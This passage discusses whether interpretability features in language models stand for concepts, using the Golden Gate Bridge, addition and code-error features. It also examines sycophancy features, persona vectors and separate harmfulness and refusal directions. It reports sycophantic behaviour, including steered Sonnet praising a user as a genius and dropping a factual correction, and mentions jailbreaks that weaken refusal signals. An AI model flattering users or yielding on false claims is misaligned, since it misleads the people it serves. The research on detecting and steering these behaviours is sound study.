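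Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, suggest another interpretation. When a feature stands for an individual, they take its activation strength to measure roughly how much evidence the text gives for that individual, or how salient the text makes it. On this view, a weak activation on Alcatraz needn't be a mistake, since a text about Alcatraz is more likely to mention the bridge.

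Interference would produce the same pattern. Templeton and colleagues found that the feature directions for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park beside the bridge, lie close to the bridge's own. Those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist spots in other countries are further still. Anthropic's summary of the study also lists features for the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's *Vertigo*, a film set in San Francisco, among those near the bridge's. Activity along the Alcatraz direction could therefore show up weakly along the bridge's direction.

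Templeton and colleagues observed that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. This suggests that many of the weakest activations are noise, though it doesn't show which ones.

Anthropic's researchers also held the feature at ten times its highest recorded value. When someone asks Sonnet about its physical form, it normally answers that it is an AI and has none. With the feature held this high, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour, towers and cables. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of the model with this feature raised, and it brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question.

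The description matters more than the name, because a feature that only promoted the words "Golden Gate" would probably have made the model repeat them. Here the model drew on what it had learned about the bridge, so the later layers do treat this direction as related to the bridge itself. However, the clamp set the feature to ten times the highest value it reaches on ordinary text, and clamping cannot show whether the model normally needs the feature. One could test this by removing the feature and asking the model to name the orange bridge in San Francisco. If the model still answers correctly, other features must carry the same information.

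### Tourist attractions and transit

The smallest dictionary contains a feature for popular tourist attractions, which is active on the Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. Someone who looked only at texts about the bridge could mistake it for a bridge feature. A bridge feature would not be active on the Eiffel Tower, so evidence about what a feature stands for has to include texts about things other than the bridge.

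Another feature from the same dictionary responds to transit infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. It also activates weakly on instructions for assembling machinery that specify which through-holes to use for which parts. A hole in a metal plate is not transit infrastructure, so if these activations are not noise, the feature may stand for something more general, such as a passage that lets something through.

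Steering doesn't show which label is right. When Sonnet is asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, its normal answer is to walk. With the transit feature set to five times its maximum activation, its answer was "Walk across the bridge". That answer fits the labels "transit infrastructure", "bridge" and "passage" equally well.

### A feature for addition

A concept need not be of an object. One of Sonnet's features is active in computer code on the names of functions that add numbers. A function is a named piece of code that takes some inputs and returns a result, and programmers can give it any name they like. Templeton and colleagues used the meaningless names "foo", "bar" and "goo", and changed what "bar" did:

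| What "bar" does | Is the feature active on "bar"? |
|---|---|
| adds its two inputs | yes |
| multiplies them | no |
| passes them to "foo", which adds | yes |
| passes them to "goo", which multiplies | no |

In the third case, the definition of "bar" contains no plus sign, so the model has to infer that "bar" adds because "foo" does. In the fourth, the program also defines a "foo" that adds, but "bar" doesn't use it, and the feature is inactive on "bar". The feature therefore follows what the function does, since neither the word "bar" nor a plus sign somewhere in the text can explain this pattern.

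The model also uses the feature. When Sonnet had to work out the result of code that adds, this feature had one of the ten largest estimated effects on its answer. The researchers also gave it code that multiplies 1 by 2 and held the feature at five times its maximum activation. Sonnet answered 3 instead of 2, and said that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

These results leave open whether the feature represents the idea of addition or is a step in performing it. Templeton and colleagues describe it as the function of addition being performed by the model. Sonnet's explanation is some evidence that the feature represents the idea, because a unit that only did the arithmetic would not obviously change how the model describes the code. One could also interpret the feature's activity on "bar" as a claim that "bar" adds, which would make that activity closer to a proposition.

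Other features stand for relations. Some are active at a particular position in a list, whether the list contains numbers, letters or people's names. They are inactive on the first line of a text made up of several lists, probably because the model hasn't yet processed enough text to detect the lists.

### How many named things have a feature?

Many of the features in the Sonnet dictionaries stand for individual people and countries. The features for Margaret Thatcher, Amelia Earhart and Rosalind Franklin activate on the person's name, on descriptions of her and on the historical background. Many of the country features also activate on descriptions of the country.

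To find out how complete the dictionaries were, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features that activated most strongly on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature, and a human rater judged whether any of the explanations singled out the concept. "Mid-20th-century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not have counted, but "especially Richard Feynman" would just have passed. The coverage figures therefore depend partly on how the explanations are worded.

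Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London and name dozens of streets in many areas, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary.

How often a concept appears in the training data explains much of whether it has its own feature. Chemical elements that appeared often almost always had one, and rare elements usually did not. Cities, animals and foods showed a similar pattern. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents still in use. For the largest dictionary, that is a little under one in 12 million. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion latents in use to have an even chance, some 85 times as many as the largest one had.

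A missing feature is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept, partly because two features can specify one thing together. Templeton and colleagues give the example of "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which would be enough to pick out New York City.

### Is the feature following the concept or the word?

The Golden Gate Bridge is a carefully chosen example. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to repeat the Sonnet results on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model from Meta, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 latents in each of its 32 layers. Three of the features they found show how differently similar labels can turn out:

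| Automatic label | Layer | Active on | Effect of lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mentions of coffee and related terms" | 18 | coffee and espresso, in English, German and Japanese | the model wrote about a vague health product instead of Brazilian coffee |
| "references to coffee" | 29 | "coffee shop" and "coffin" | the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin" |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | 18 | the word "exposure", including in photography | the model wrote less about exposure, in both senses |

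The feature in layer 18 is a good candidate for representing the concept of coffee. It activated more strongly the more closely a sentence related to coffee, and increasing its activation made the model name coffee instead of a margarita as its favourite drink. However, it didn't activate on some specialist words, such as "ristretto".

The feature in layer 29 responds to the letters "coff". When the researchers lowered its activation, the model could still write about coffins but avoided the word "coffin", so the concept was evidently still available without this feature. Layer 29 is near the end of the model, where many features help to choose the next token, and this may be one of them. Depth is not a reliable guide, though, because a feature that the automatic labeller assigned to Morocco is in layer 18 and responds to other words containing "mor".

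The "exposure" feature fails in another way, because it responds the same way to chemical exposure and photographic exposure, which have little in common apart from the word. A feature for the concept of danger should distinguish them.

Ronge and colleagues picked examples to illustrate their points and did not measure how common such failures are. The Sonnet dictionary is about a thousand times larger than each of theirs, and a larger dictionary might have separate features for coffee and coffins. Still, a plausible automatic label is not enough to show that a feature stands for a concept. Both "coffee" features had one, and the difference appeared only when someone tested them on text chosen to distinguish a concept from a word.

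Some features generalise well beyond words. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature for eyes, which Tarng and colleagues identified in 2025. It is active on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the colon in ":)", and on lines of code that draw eyes in an image. Features for programming syntax generalise less. In Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that some features for Python code also worked on Java, a related language, but not on Haskell, which is very different from Python.

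Rewording a text tests the same thing on a smaller scale. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to write 50 versions of each text, replacing one word with a synonym in each version. They added "The previous sentence is about" to the end of each version and compared which latents were most active on the last token. In three open models, only 66–73% of the most active latents were the same as for the original text.

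This is probably weaker evidence against concept features than it seems, because no synonym switched off any of the five strongest latents that Li and colleagues tracked for each text. Only weaker latents changed, and some of these should change, since synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing. But an adversary who searches for the most damaging replacement word can switch off most of the strong latents too, even though a probe can still identify the text's topic from the model's activations.

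The opposite test is to change one thing that should matter and leave the rest alone. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They matched latents to attributes that people had marked in photographs, then made pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, such as a bird whose belly is plain in one and striped in the other. When the belly changes from plain to striped, the latents for "striped belly" should switch on and those for "plain belly" should switch off.

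Larger dictionaries matched the human annotations better, but their latents tended to respond less accurately when only one attribute changed. A latent can match the annotation "striped belly" in ordinary photographs because it responds to a background or another marking that birds with striped bellies often share. Such a latent won't respond when only the belly changes.

The same difficulty arises for the bridge feature, because texts about the Golden Gate Bridge are nearly always about San Francisco too. If a text described a red suspension bridge in San Francisco without naming it, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge should become much less active when "San Francisco" is changed to "Lisbon", which also has a red suspension bridge, or when "bridge" is changed to "opera house".

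### What philosophers require of a concept

Even a feature that passed all these tests might not count as a concept. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a concept as a mental representation that refers to things in the world and can combine with others in deliberate, conscious thought. Under this definition, reliably sorting inputs into categories is not enough. For example, English speakers hear "r" and "l" as different categories of sound, but they may have no concept of either sound because they may have no representation of it that they can use in deliberate thought.

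Nobody knows whether language models are conscious, so on the strictest interpretation of this definition nobody can say whether any feature is a concept. Researchers who study animals often use a looser standard, asking whether an animal's behaviour depends on a representation more abstract than anything it can perceive. The Golden Gate Bridge feature would probably meet a similar standard, since it is active on both sentences and pictures.

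The requirement that concepts recombine can be tested without settling whether the system is conscious. The philosopher Gareth Evans stated it in 1982 as the generality constraint. Suppose that someone can think that *a* is *F*, for example that the Golden Gate Bridge is closed. They must then also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for any other property *G* they have a concept of, and that *b* is *F*, for any other thing *b* they can think about. In symbols:

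$$\text{if a thinker can think } F(a) \text{ and } G(b), \text{ then the thinker can also think } G(a) \text{ and } F(b)$$

A system with ten concepts of things and ten of properties can form a hundred thoughts by pairing each thing with each property. A system that had only memorised a list of sentences might lack any number of these thoughts.

Two features being active at once doesn't show which property belongs to which thing. "The Golden Gate Bridge is closed and the Eiffel Tower is open" could activate the same four features as a sentence that swaps the two landmarks. If the model just added the four feature directions, the sum would be the same for both sentences and wouldn't show which landmark is closed. A transformer can avoid this because it keeps a separate vector for each token. In Beckmann and Queloz's example, "A scared, winged creature", a layer's attention can bring information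 about the adjectives to the token "creature", so that both properties are linked to the creature.

A researcher could test a feature against Evans's constraint by giving the model the sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge is closed today" and replacing the bridge feature's activity with that of an Eiffel Tower feature. The model should then say that the Eiffel Tower is closed and that visitors to Paris will have to change their plans. The same swap should work for many things and properties, including pairs unlikely to occur in the training data, such as the Sistine Chapel and being made of glass. Fluent writing about a glass chapel would not be enough, because the model might produce it without using the feature being tested.

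The addition feature comes closest of those described here to meeting the constraint. The researchers could connect addition to a name that normally has nothing to do with it, directly or through another function, and the feature still activated. But they tried few names and contrasted addition with only one other operation. Clamping the bridge feature gives weaker evidence of recombination. It made the model combine the bridge with a question about its own physical form, but also bring up the bridge where it was irrelevant.

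*The Generality of Particular Thought* (2010) argues against Evans's strong version of the generality constraint and for a weaker one. If only a weaker version is true, a model could fail on some odd combinations and still have the concept, but it would still have to succeed on a reasonable range of ordinary ones.

### Do networks have something like concepts?

Beckmann and Queloz think that features can stand for concepts, and their main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature. They claim only that it works like a human concept in several respects: it brings together many ways of referring to the bridge, its strongest activations are specific to the bridge, and the model uses it to produce output. They add that, for some philosophers, having a concept is largely a matter of connecting it to other concepts. On this view, nobody has the concept of a bachelor without connecting it to being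 unmarried. They argue that a network's MLP layers make such connections, for instance from "cat" to "mammal".

They consider a sceptic who replies that we should expect all this from any good predictor of text. To predict text efficiently, a model needs internal variables that correlate with the things people write about. Finding a variable that correlates with the Golden Gate Bridge would then show that the model compresses text well, but not that anything inside it is *about* the bridge.

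Beckmann and Queloz answer that the feature is more than a correlate because changing it changes what the model writes. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the feature does nothing, but it doesn't fully answer the sceptic. The "coff" feature in Llama also affects what the model writes, and nobody would call it a concept of coffee. To count as a concept of the bridge, the feature should affect what the model infers about where the bridge is, what it looks like and what would happen if it closed. The clamped model's description of the bridge's towers and cables is some evidence of this. Beckmann and Queloz also explain how a network could store the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco as a strong connection from one feature to another, but this is an idealised example, not a measurement of Sonnet.

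They also mention the clamped model's claim to be the bridge when discussing the requirement that one can apply a concept wrongly. But the researchers had forced the feature on, so the mistake was hardly the model's own. A better example would be a passage about the Brooklyn Bridge that activated the feature without clamping and led the model to confuse the two bridges.

False beliefs about the bridge would not count against the model in the same way. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of people who think arthritis can occur in muscles. They are wrong, because it is a disease of the joints, but they can be wrong about arthritis only if their concept refers to it. Likewise, a model that gives the wrong opening date for the Golden Gate Bridge may still have a concept of it.

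## Does a sycophancy feature stand for sycophancy or produce it?

A label such as "sycophancy" could name something that a feature represents or something that the model does, because a language model can itself be sycophantic. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" is less ambiguous because it names an object, not a behaviour.

### The sycophantic praise feature

Templeton and colleagues found a feature for sycophantic praise in the smallest of their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. The texts that activate it most strongly are mainly dialogue in which someone grovels before a powerful person. One is a toast to "the honest, greatest, and most popular Emperor Nero", and in another a character calls someone "your Czarness".

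To see what the feature does, the researchers gave Sonnet a message from a user who claimed to have come up with a new saying, "Stop and smell the roses". Sonnet normally answered that the saying is well known and goes back to at least the 1800s. With the feature held at five times its highest recorded value, Sonnet called the saying brilliant and the user "an unmatched genius", and it no longer corrected the false claim.

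Neither observation shows that the feature is active when Sonnet flatters someone without steering. Chalmers describes it as active when the model is being sycophantic, but the published examples show fictional characters and other people flattering each other. The text used to train the dictionaries contained no conversations in the format Sonnet uses with users. In the roses example, Sonnet was not sycophantic until the researchers raised the feature's activation. A single steered answer is also weak evidence of what a feature does in general. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the effects of steering vary with the prompt and sometimes go against the intended direction.

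The largest Sonnet dictionary has a separate feature for sarcastic praise, which is active on forum comments such as one telling someone that their massive intellect is wasted there. Sarcastic and sycophantic praise share many words, so if the sycophantic praise feature were inactive on the sarcastic comments, it would have to depend on more than vocabulary.

### Four readings and how to test them

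A sycophancy feature might detect flattering text, represent the concept of flattery, form part of the model's disposition to flatter, or encode a goal of flattering the user.

As Chalmers argues, being sycophantic doesn't require the concept of sycophancy. A small child can learn that praising a grandparent's cooking leads to sweets, and a model could learn to praise users because training rewarded it. So a model's flattery is poor evidence that a concept of flattery is active inside it. Chalmers allows that the concept might be active anyway, for instance if the model had the explicit goal "I will be sycophantic", but he doesn't think the published results settle this.

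A model could also understand flattery or lying without ever doing either. Templeton and colleagues were not surprised to find features like this one, because the large amount of text used to train a model includes many descriptions of "sycophantic yes-men".

A model can be disposed to flatter even while it is doing algebra, so the disposition, like a dispositional belief, would lie in its weights. A feature could at most be a state through which the disposition operates when the model flatters someone.

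A goal involves more than a tendency to behave in a certain way. Ward (2026) argues that saying a state represents an outcome to bring about helps explain how a system reaches the same outcome when conditions vary. The state must therefore contribute to the outcome without being tied to any one behaviour. A feature that only produces compliments would not represent a goal in this sense. A goal of flattering the user should also lead the model to flatter users who dislike compliments in other ways, such as by asking for their expert advice.

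Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that the word "sycophancy" implies a motive. In ancient Athens it applied to people who made false accusations for personal advantage, and today it suggests insincerity for gain. The studies they reviewed measured whether models change their answers to match the user, which doesn't require a motive. They recommend a term like "agreeableness bias" for such results.

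The four readings predict different patterns of activity:

| Situation | Detector of flattering text | Concept of flattery | Part of the disposition | Goal of flattering the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads a toast to Nero | active | active | inactive | inactive |
| The model reads a dry account of why courtiers flatter kings | inactive | active | inactive | inactive |
| The model is about to overpraise a user's poem | inactive until the praise begins | perhaps active | active | active |
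| The user hates compliments, so the model flatters them by asking for advice | inactive | perhaps active | depends on how general the disposition is | active |

The Sonnet feature was active on the toast to Nero, which seems to count against the last two readings, but it could be active there because it helps to produce the next flattering word. A language model processes a text by predicting how it continues, and a grovelling speech usually continues with more grovelling.

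The steering experiment is evidence that the feature is not only a detector, since raising a detector's activation should not make the model flatter anyone. It is also weak evidence against the feature standing for the concept of flattery. Raising the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Sonnet talk about the bridge, so raising a concept of flattery might have made it talk about flattery, but Sonnet flattered the user instead.

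If the feature is part of the disposition to flatter, removing it should make the model flatter people less. If removing it has no effect, the feature may still be part of the disposition. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind the assistant character that chatbots adopt, gives two reasons why removing one latent understates its role. The autoencoder may have split the same information among several latents, and the model may recompute that information at a later token. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports an example from small open models: suppressing any one of three features left the model's answers to unrelated control tasks intact, but suppressing all three together reduced those answers to placeholder text.

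They also steered with features whose activating texts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning statements in which a model says it is an AI. One model's steered text switched to a contemplative voice, and another's switched to a collective "we". In these cases the label described when the feature was active but was a poor predictor of its effect on the text.

### Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise

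Sonnet's answer about the roses contained two kinds of sycophancy, because the model praised the user and also went along with a false claim. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether these have the same cause inside a model. They did not use sparse autoencoders. Instead, they collected examples with and without a behaviour and subtracted the average activations:

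$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+}\mathbf{h}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-}\mathbf{h}(x)$$

Here $D^+$ contains the examples that show the behaviour, $D^-$ contains those that don't, and $\mathbf{h}(x)$ is the activation for example $x$. The result $\mathbf{w}$ is called a difference-in-means direction.

The examples were simple sums and facts that the model got right when asked neutrally. A user might say, "I believe 18 − 12 = 5", and ask for the answer. If the model answers 5, that is sycophantic agreement. If the user says 6 and the model answers 6, that is genuine agreement. The model can add praise, such as "You are brilliant", to either answer.

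Their main model was Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba. In layers 2–10, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost the same, with a cosine of about 0.99. (A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular.) The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with each of the other two at every layer.

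Vennemeyer and colleagues then added each direction to the residual stream to see which behaviours changed. The table gives the average change over all layers, in percentage points, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviours in brackets:

| Direction used for steering | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 (1.0) | 7.1 (0.6) |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 (0.4) | 7.6 (2.2) |
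| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 (0.4) | 38.8 (7.9) |

These results are good evidence that one dial for "sycophancy" doesn't control everything that people call by that name. They are weaker evidence that the model has a unit devoted to sycophantic agreement. Suppose that it has only a direction $\mathbf{a}$ for agreeing with the user and a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{f}$ for giving a false answer. Sycophantic agreement is then $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{f}$, because the model agrees and is wrong, and genuine agreement is $\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{f}$. If right and wrong answers are equally common among agreements and disagreements, subtracting averages gives directions proportional to these two sums, and the cosine between them is

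$$\cos\theta = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert^2-\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert^2+\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert^2}$$

A cosine of 0.99 would mean that $\mathbf{f}$ is about 7% as long as $\mathbf{a}$, and a cosine of 0.07 would mean that $\mathbf{f}$ is about 93% as long. The measured cosines could therefore come from a model that represents agreement in its early layers and falsehood only in later ones.

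The steering results fit this explanation too. When the user is wrong, both parts of $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{f}$ push the model towards the user's answer. When the user is right, $\mathbf{a}$ pushes towards the user's answer and $\mathbf{f}$ pushes away, so genuine agreement hardly changes. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception. One could test the simpler explanation by checking whether their direction is also active when the model gives a wrong answer that no user suggested.

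The separation was less clean in more realistic conversations. On a benchmark in which users keep pressing a false assumption over several turns, adding the sycophantic agreement direction made Qwen3-30B give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine agreement direction. But the two directions had similar effects on the number of times the model changed its position, increasing it by 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

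They had no realistic benchmark for praise. They also counted all exaggerated praise of the user as sycophantic, whether or not the user deserved it, so their direction may stand for effusive praise in general. The same may be true of Sonnet's feature. Steering Qwen3-30B towards praise rarely made it accept false claims, whereas Sonnet accepted the claim about the roses. This may be because Sonnet's feature was set to an extreme value, or because it is hard to praise someone for inventing a saying while telling them that they didn't.

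### Facts, opinions and motives

A model can agree with a user's opinion without saying anything false. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared this kind of agreement with giving in on a matter of fact. They prepared conversations in which the assistant either corrects a user's false claim or stays neutral about a user's strong opinion. The user then pushes back, and the model under study writes the next reply. For each model they kept 1,000 factual conversations and 1,000 about opinions, and in half of each set the model had given in. Another language model labelled the replies, and a human agreed with its labels on 88% of a sample.

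They trained a probe on one of the two kinds of conversation and tested it on both. Each score below is the probability that the probe ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Probe trained on | Tested on facts | Tested on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
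| Llama-3.1-8B | opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, a probe for sycophancy about facts mostly works for sycophancy about opinions, and vice versa, but in Llama such probes transfer much worse. The steering directions for the two kinds are also similar in Gemma (cosine +0.84) but nearly orthogonal in Llama (−0.11). In Llama, steering with a separate direction for each kind reduced sycophancy more than steering with one combined direction. The lowest rates reached without spoiling too many replies were 9% with separate directions and 11% with the combined one for facts, and 7% and 14% for opinions.

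A feature labelled "sycophancy" could therefore be accurate in one model and too broad in another. The study can't explain the difference, because it covers only one model of each family. Baez and colleagues also warn that the sets of conversations may differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy. Still, the Gemma result suggests that giving in can have its own direction, because a direction that mainly marked false answers shouldn't work so well on opinions.

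Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by motive instead, which bears more directly on the goal reading. They wrote system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, for three characters: one who agrees with people out of warmth, one who does so to win approval, and one who does so out of fear of conflict. Gemma-2-9B played each of these characters and a neutral one in the same 948 situations involving social pressure.

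From layer 14 on, a probe identified with 100% accuracy which character the model was playing. A language model given only the replies picked the right character from five, including an especially blunt one, 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised the approval-seeker 72% of the time but the conflict-avoider only 19%.

The perfect score may only show that the probe detected which instructions the model had been given, because the researchers recorded the activations at the end of a prompt that described the character. They therefore wrote 80 situations without any description of a character, and a new probe distinguished the three motives with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. However, each motive had its own kind of situation: a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, a chance of promotion or recognition, or a hostile person threatening a confrontation. A probe could tell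 these situations apart without detecting any motive in the model.

The better evidence comes from applying the original probe to the new situations. After the researchers corrected for the overall shift that the character descriptions cause, the probe was right 58% of the time at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22, compared with 33% for guessing. So the instructions and the situations produce states that have something in common. The common element could be a motive, but it could also be the model's understanding of what kind of person would agree here, and why.

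Jain and colleagues also added the directions for each character to the model while it played the neutral one. This recovered about 98% of the change in behaviour for the approval-seeker. The averages for the warm and fearful characters were 86% and 40%, but the results varied so much between situations that these averages mean little. Removing the directions while the model played a character had less than 7% of the effect of removing the whole layer's output, so the model doesn't depend on them. The researchers have not yet tried to steer the model from one motive to another and don't claim that it feels warmth or fear.

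### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the difference-in-means method for character traits and called the resulting directions persona vectors. Their traits included evil, sycophancy, hallucination (making things up) and humour. Researchers have since extracted vectors for many other traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses 19 general traits, such as sarcastic and conscientious, and calls them dispositions.

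A persona vector depends on how researchers first describe the trait. *Steering at the Source* (2026) describes a sycophantic model as one that emphasises "praise and agreement" and tells users what they want to hear. A vector based on this description mixes praise with agreement, which Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer separately. The vector can still work, because a direction averaged over both kinds of example partly aligns with the direction for each. So successful steering with it isn't evidence that the model has a single unit for sycophancy.

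The vectors are present before a model becomes an assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed them through pretraining, the stage in which a model only learns to predict text, and found that they changed mostly in its early part. The sycophantic text the models wrote had a stable mix of elements and rarely included emotional validation.

A model at this stage has no users to please and no assistant character, so a direction for sycophancy found there more plausibly reflects what the model has learned about how sycophantic people talk. Later training could then make the assistant one of the characters who talk that way, which would turn the model's knowledge of the trait into part of its own disposition. If so, the correct interpretation of the feature could change during training even though its direction stays nearly the same. Vectors for emotions, as well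 as those for sycophancy, can affect how sycophantic a model is.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Chatbots usually refuse harmful requests, so a feature that is active on such requests could represent harmfulness or produce the refusal. Earlier researchers had found a direction that controls refusal, and many assumed that it also represented harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this assumption using harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

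They looked at the activation at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the formatting that closes the user's turn. At the first position, harmful requests that the model went on to accept resembled other harmful requests, and at the second they resembled other accepted requests. Harmless requests that the model refused resembled other harmless requests at the first position and other refused requests at the second. So the model seems to encode harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal a few tokens later.

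The difference between harmful and harmless requests at the earlier token gave them a harmfulness direction, which in Llama 2 has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a task in which a judgement of harm leads to a word of acceptance. They described a request and asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no:

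| Request | Normal answer | With a change along the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the answer to match a changed judgement, even when this replaced a word of refusal with one of acceptance. The refusal direction led to "No" in both cases. For the bomb, "No" means that the request is harmless, which is an odd answer from a model that has decided to refuse. The direction seems to promote words of refusal whatever they mean in context. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers accepted that the refusal direction may work in this shallow way, without a real decision to decline.

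In ordinary use, a model can also represent a request as harmful without refusing it. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, weaken the refusal signal while the activations still mark the request as harmful. Retraining a model to accept harmful requests also leaves its harmfulness signal mostly unchanged. Zhao and colleagues used that signal to detect jailbreaks that rely on persuasion. They identified 75% of these jailbreaks for the open model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained for this purpose.

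Later studies support the separation between harm and refusal in other models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a model that handles English and several Indian languages, and found that harm was easiest to detect at layer 9, while the change that accompanies refusal kept growing into the late layers. This can explain why a model that recognises harm in every language refuses more reliably in some than in others. When the researchers added the harm direction at layer 10, its effect on words of refusal faded before the output, so representing harm may not be enough to make every model refuse.

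### States that both describe and direct

For refusal, researchers found one direction for the model's judgement that a request is harmful and another for refusing it. Claude 3 Sonnet's sycophantic praise feature is a single direction that is active on flattery and, when amplified, makes the model produce it. Ruth Millikan calls states that both represent something and direct behaviour "pushmi-pullyu representations".

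*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) uses a grocery list to distinguish directive from descriptive representations. If you take the list to the shop, you are supposed to make the contents of your bag match it, so the list is directive. If you use the same list as an inventory of what is already in the bag, it is descriptive, and any mismatch is an error in the list. Millikan proposes that some representations are both at once, and names them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. An animal's alarm call, for example, both indicates that a predator is near and makes the others flee. They needn't first conclude that there is danger and then work out what to do.

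The praise feature fits this idea well. For a model that predicts text, recognising a flattering speech and continuing it are nearly the same task. A single state could both mark the text as flattery and make the next words flattering. This would explain why the toast to Nero activates the feature and why raising it makes Sonnet's replies effusive.

If this is right, the same feature can both detect flattery and produce it. But the idea may be too broad to be useful. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that function-based theories like Millikan's imply that *all* representations both describe and direct. In that case, describing the praise feature this way wouldn't distinguish it from the bridge feature. Some philosophers reply that the idea doesn't depend on those theories, and that if the two conflict, we should give up the theories.

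Even without Artiga's objection, the idea doesn't settle whether the feature is a concept. Millikan thinks a purely descriptive state is useful only to a system that can combine it with separate goals. If a model can use the same state for different purposes, the state is a description the model acts on, not one fused with an instruction. The harmfulness direction seems to be such a description, because it affects both whether the model refuses and how it answers a question about harm. Someone with a concept of flattery can likewise use it to expose a flatterer or to avoid flattering anyone.

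The idea also assumes that the feature represents something. A state that both describes and directs can be mistaken, for instance by marking sincere praise as flattery. If nothing would count as a mistake, the feature is just one of the causes of the model's flattery, which is the disposition reading. A state that always produces the same gushing style would also fail Ward's test for directing anything.

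A variant of Zhao and colleagues' task could help to decide. A researcher could show the model a blunt review of a poem, ask whether the reviewer is flattering the poet, and amplify the praise feature while the model answers. If the feature is a concept that the model uses in its judgements, the model should start to say yes. If the feature only produces flattery, the model should still say no, though it may flatter the user in its answer.

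## Can one feature stand for a whole proposition?

A list of the concepts active in a model doesn't show what the model represents about them. Chalmers imagines a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. The system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and anyone monitoring it would want to know which. Commands aren't true or false, but the same problem arises for propositions, which are, such as "The robot killed the humans" and "The robot didn't kill the humans".

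If some features stood for whole propositions, a monitor could read them. Few features seem to do this, and the best candidate is one that responds to errors in computer code.

### The code error feature

Templeton and colleagues found this feature, which responds to "rihgt" in code but not in English prose, using a Python function that should add two inputs but returns "left + rihgt". It was also active on similar bugs they put into C and Scheme programs. It responded to errors other than typos too, including code that divides by zero, asks a function to repeat a message −1 times, adds a string to an integer, or asserts that 1 equals 2. They conclude that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, though they suspect that many other features represent particular kinds of error.

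Raising the feature on a correct function made Sonnet output a false error message stating that Python can't add two integers. Lowering it on the faulty function made Sonnet predict the answer 3, as if the variable had been spelt correctly. When the researchers also added the prompt for a new line of code, Sonnet rewrote the function without the typo. They warn that this result depends on the details of Sonnet's prompt.

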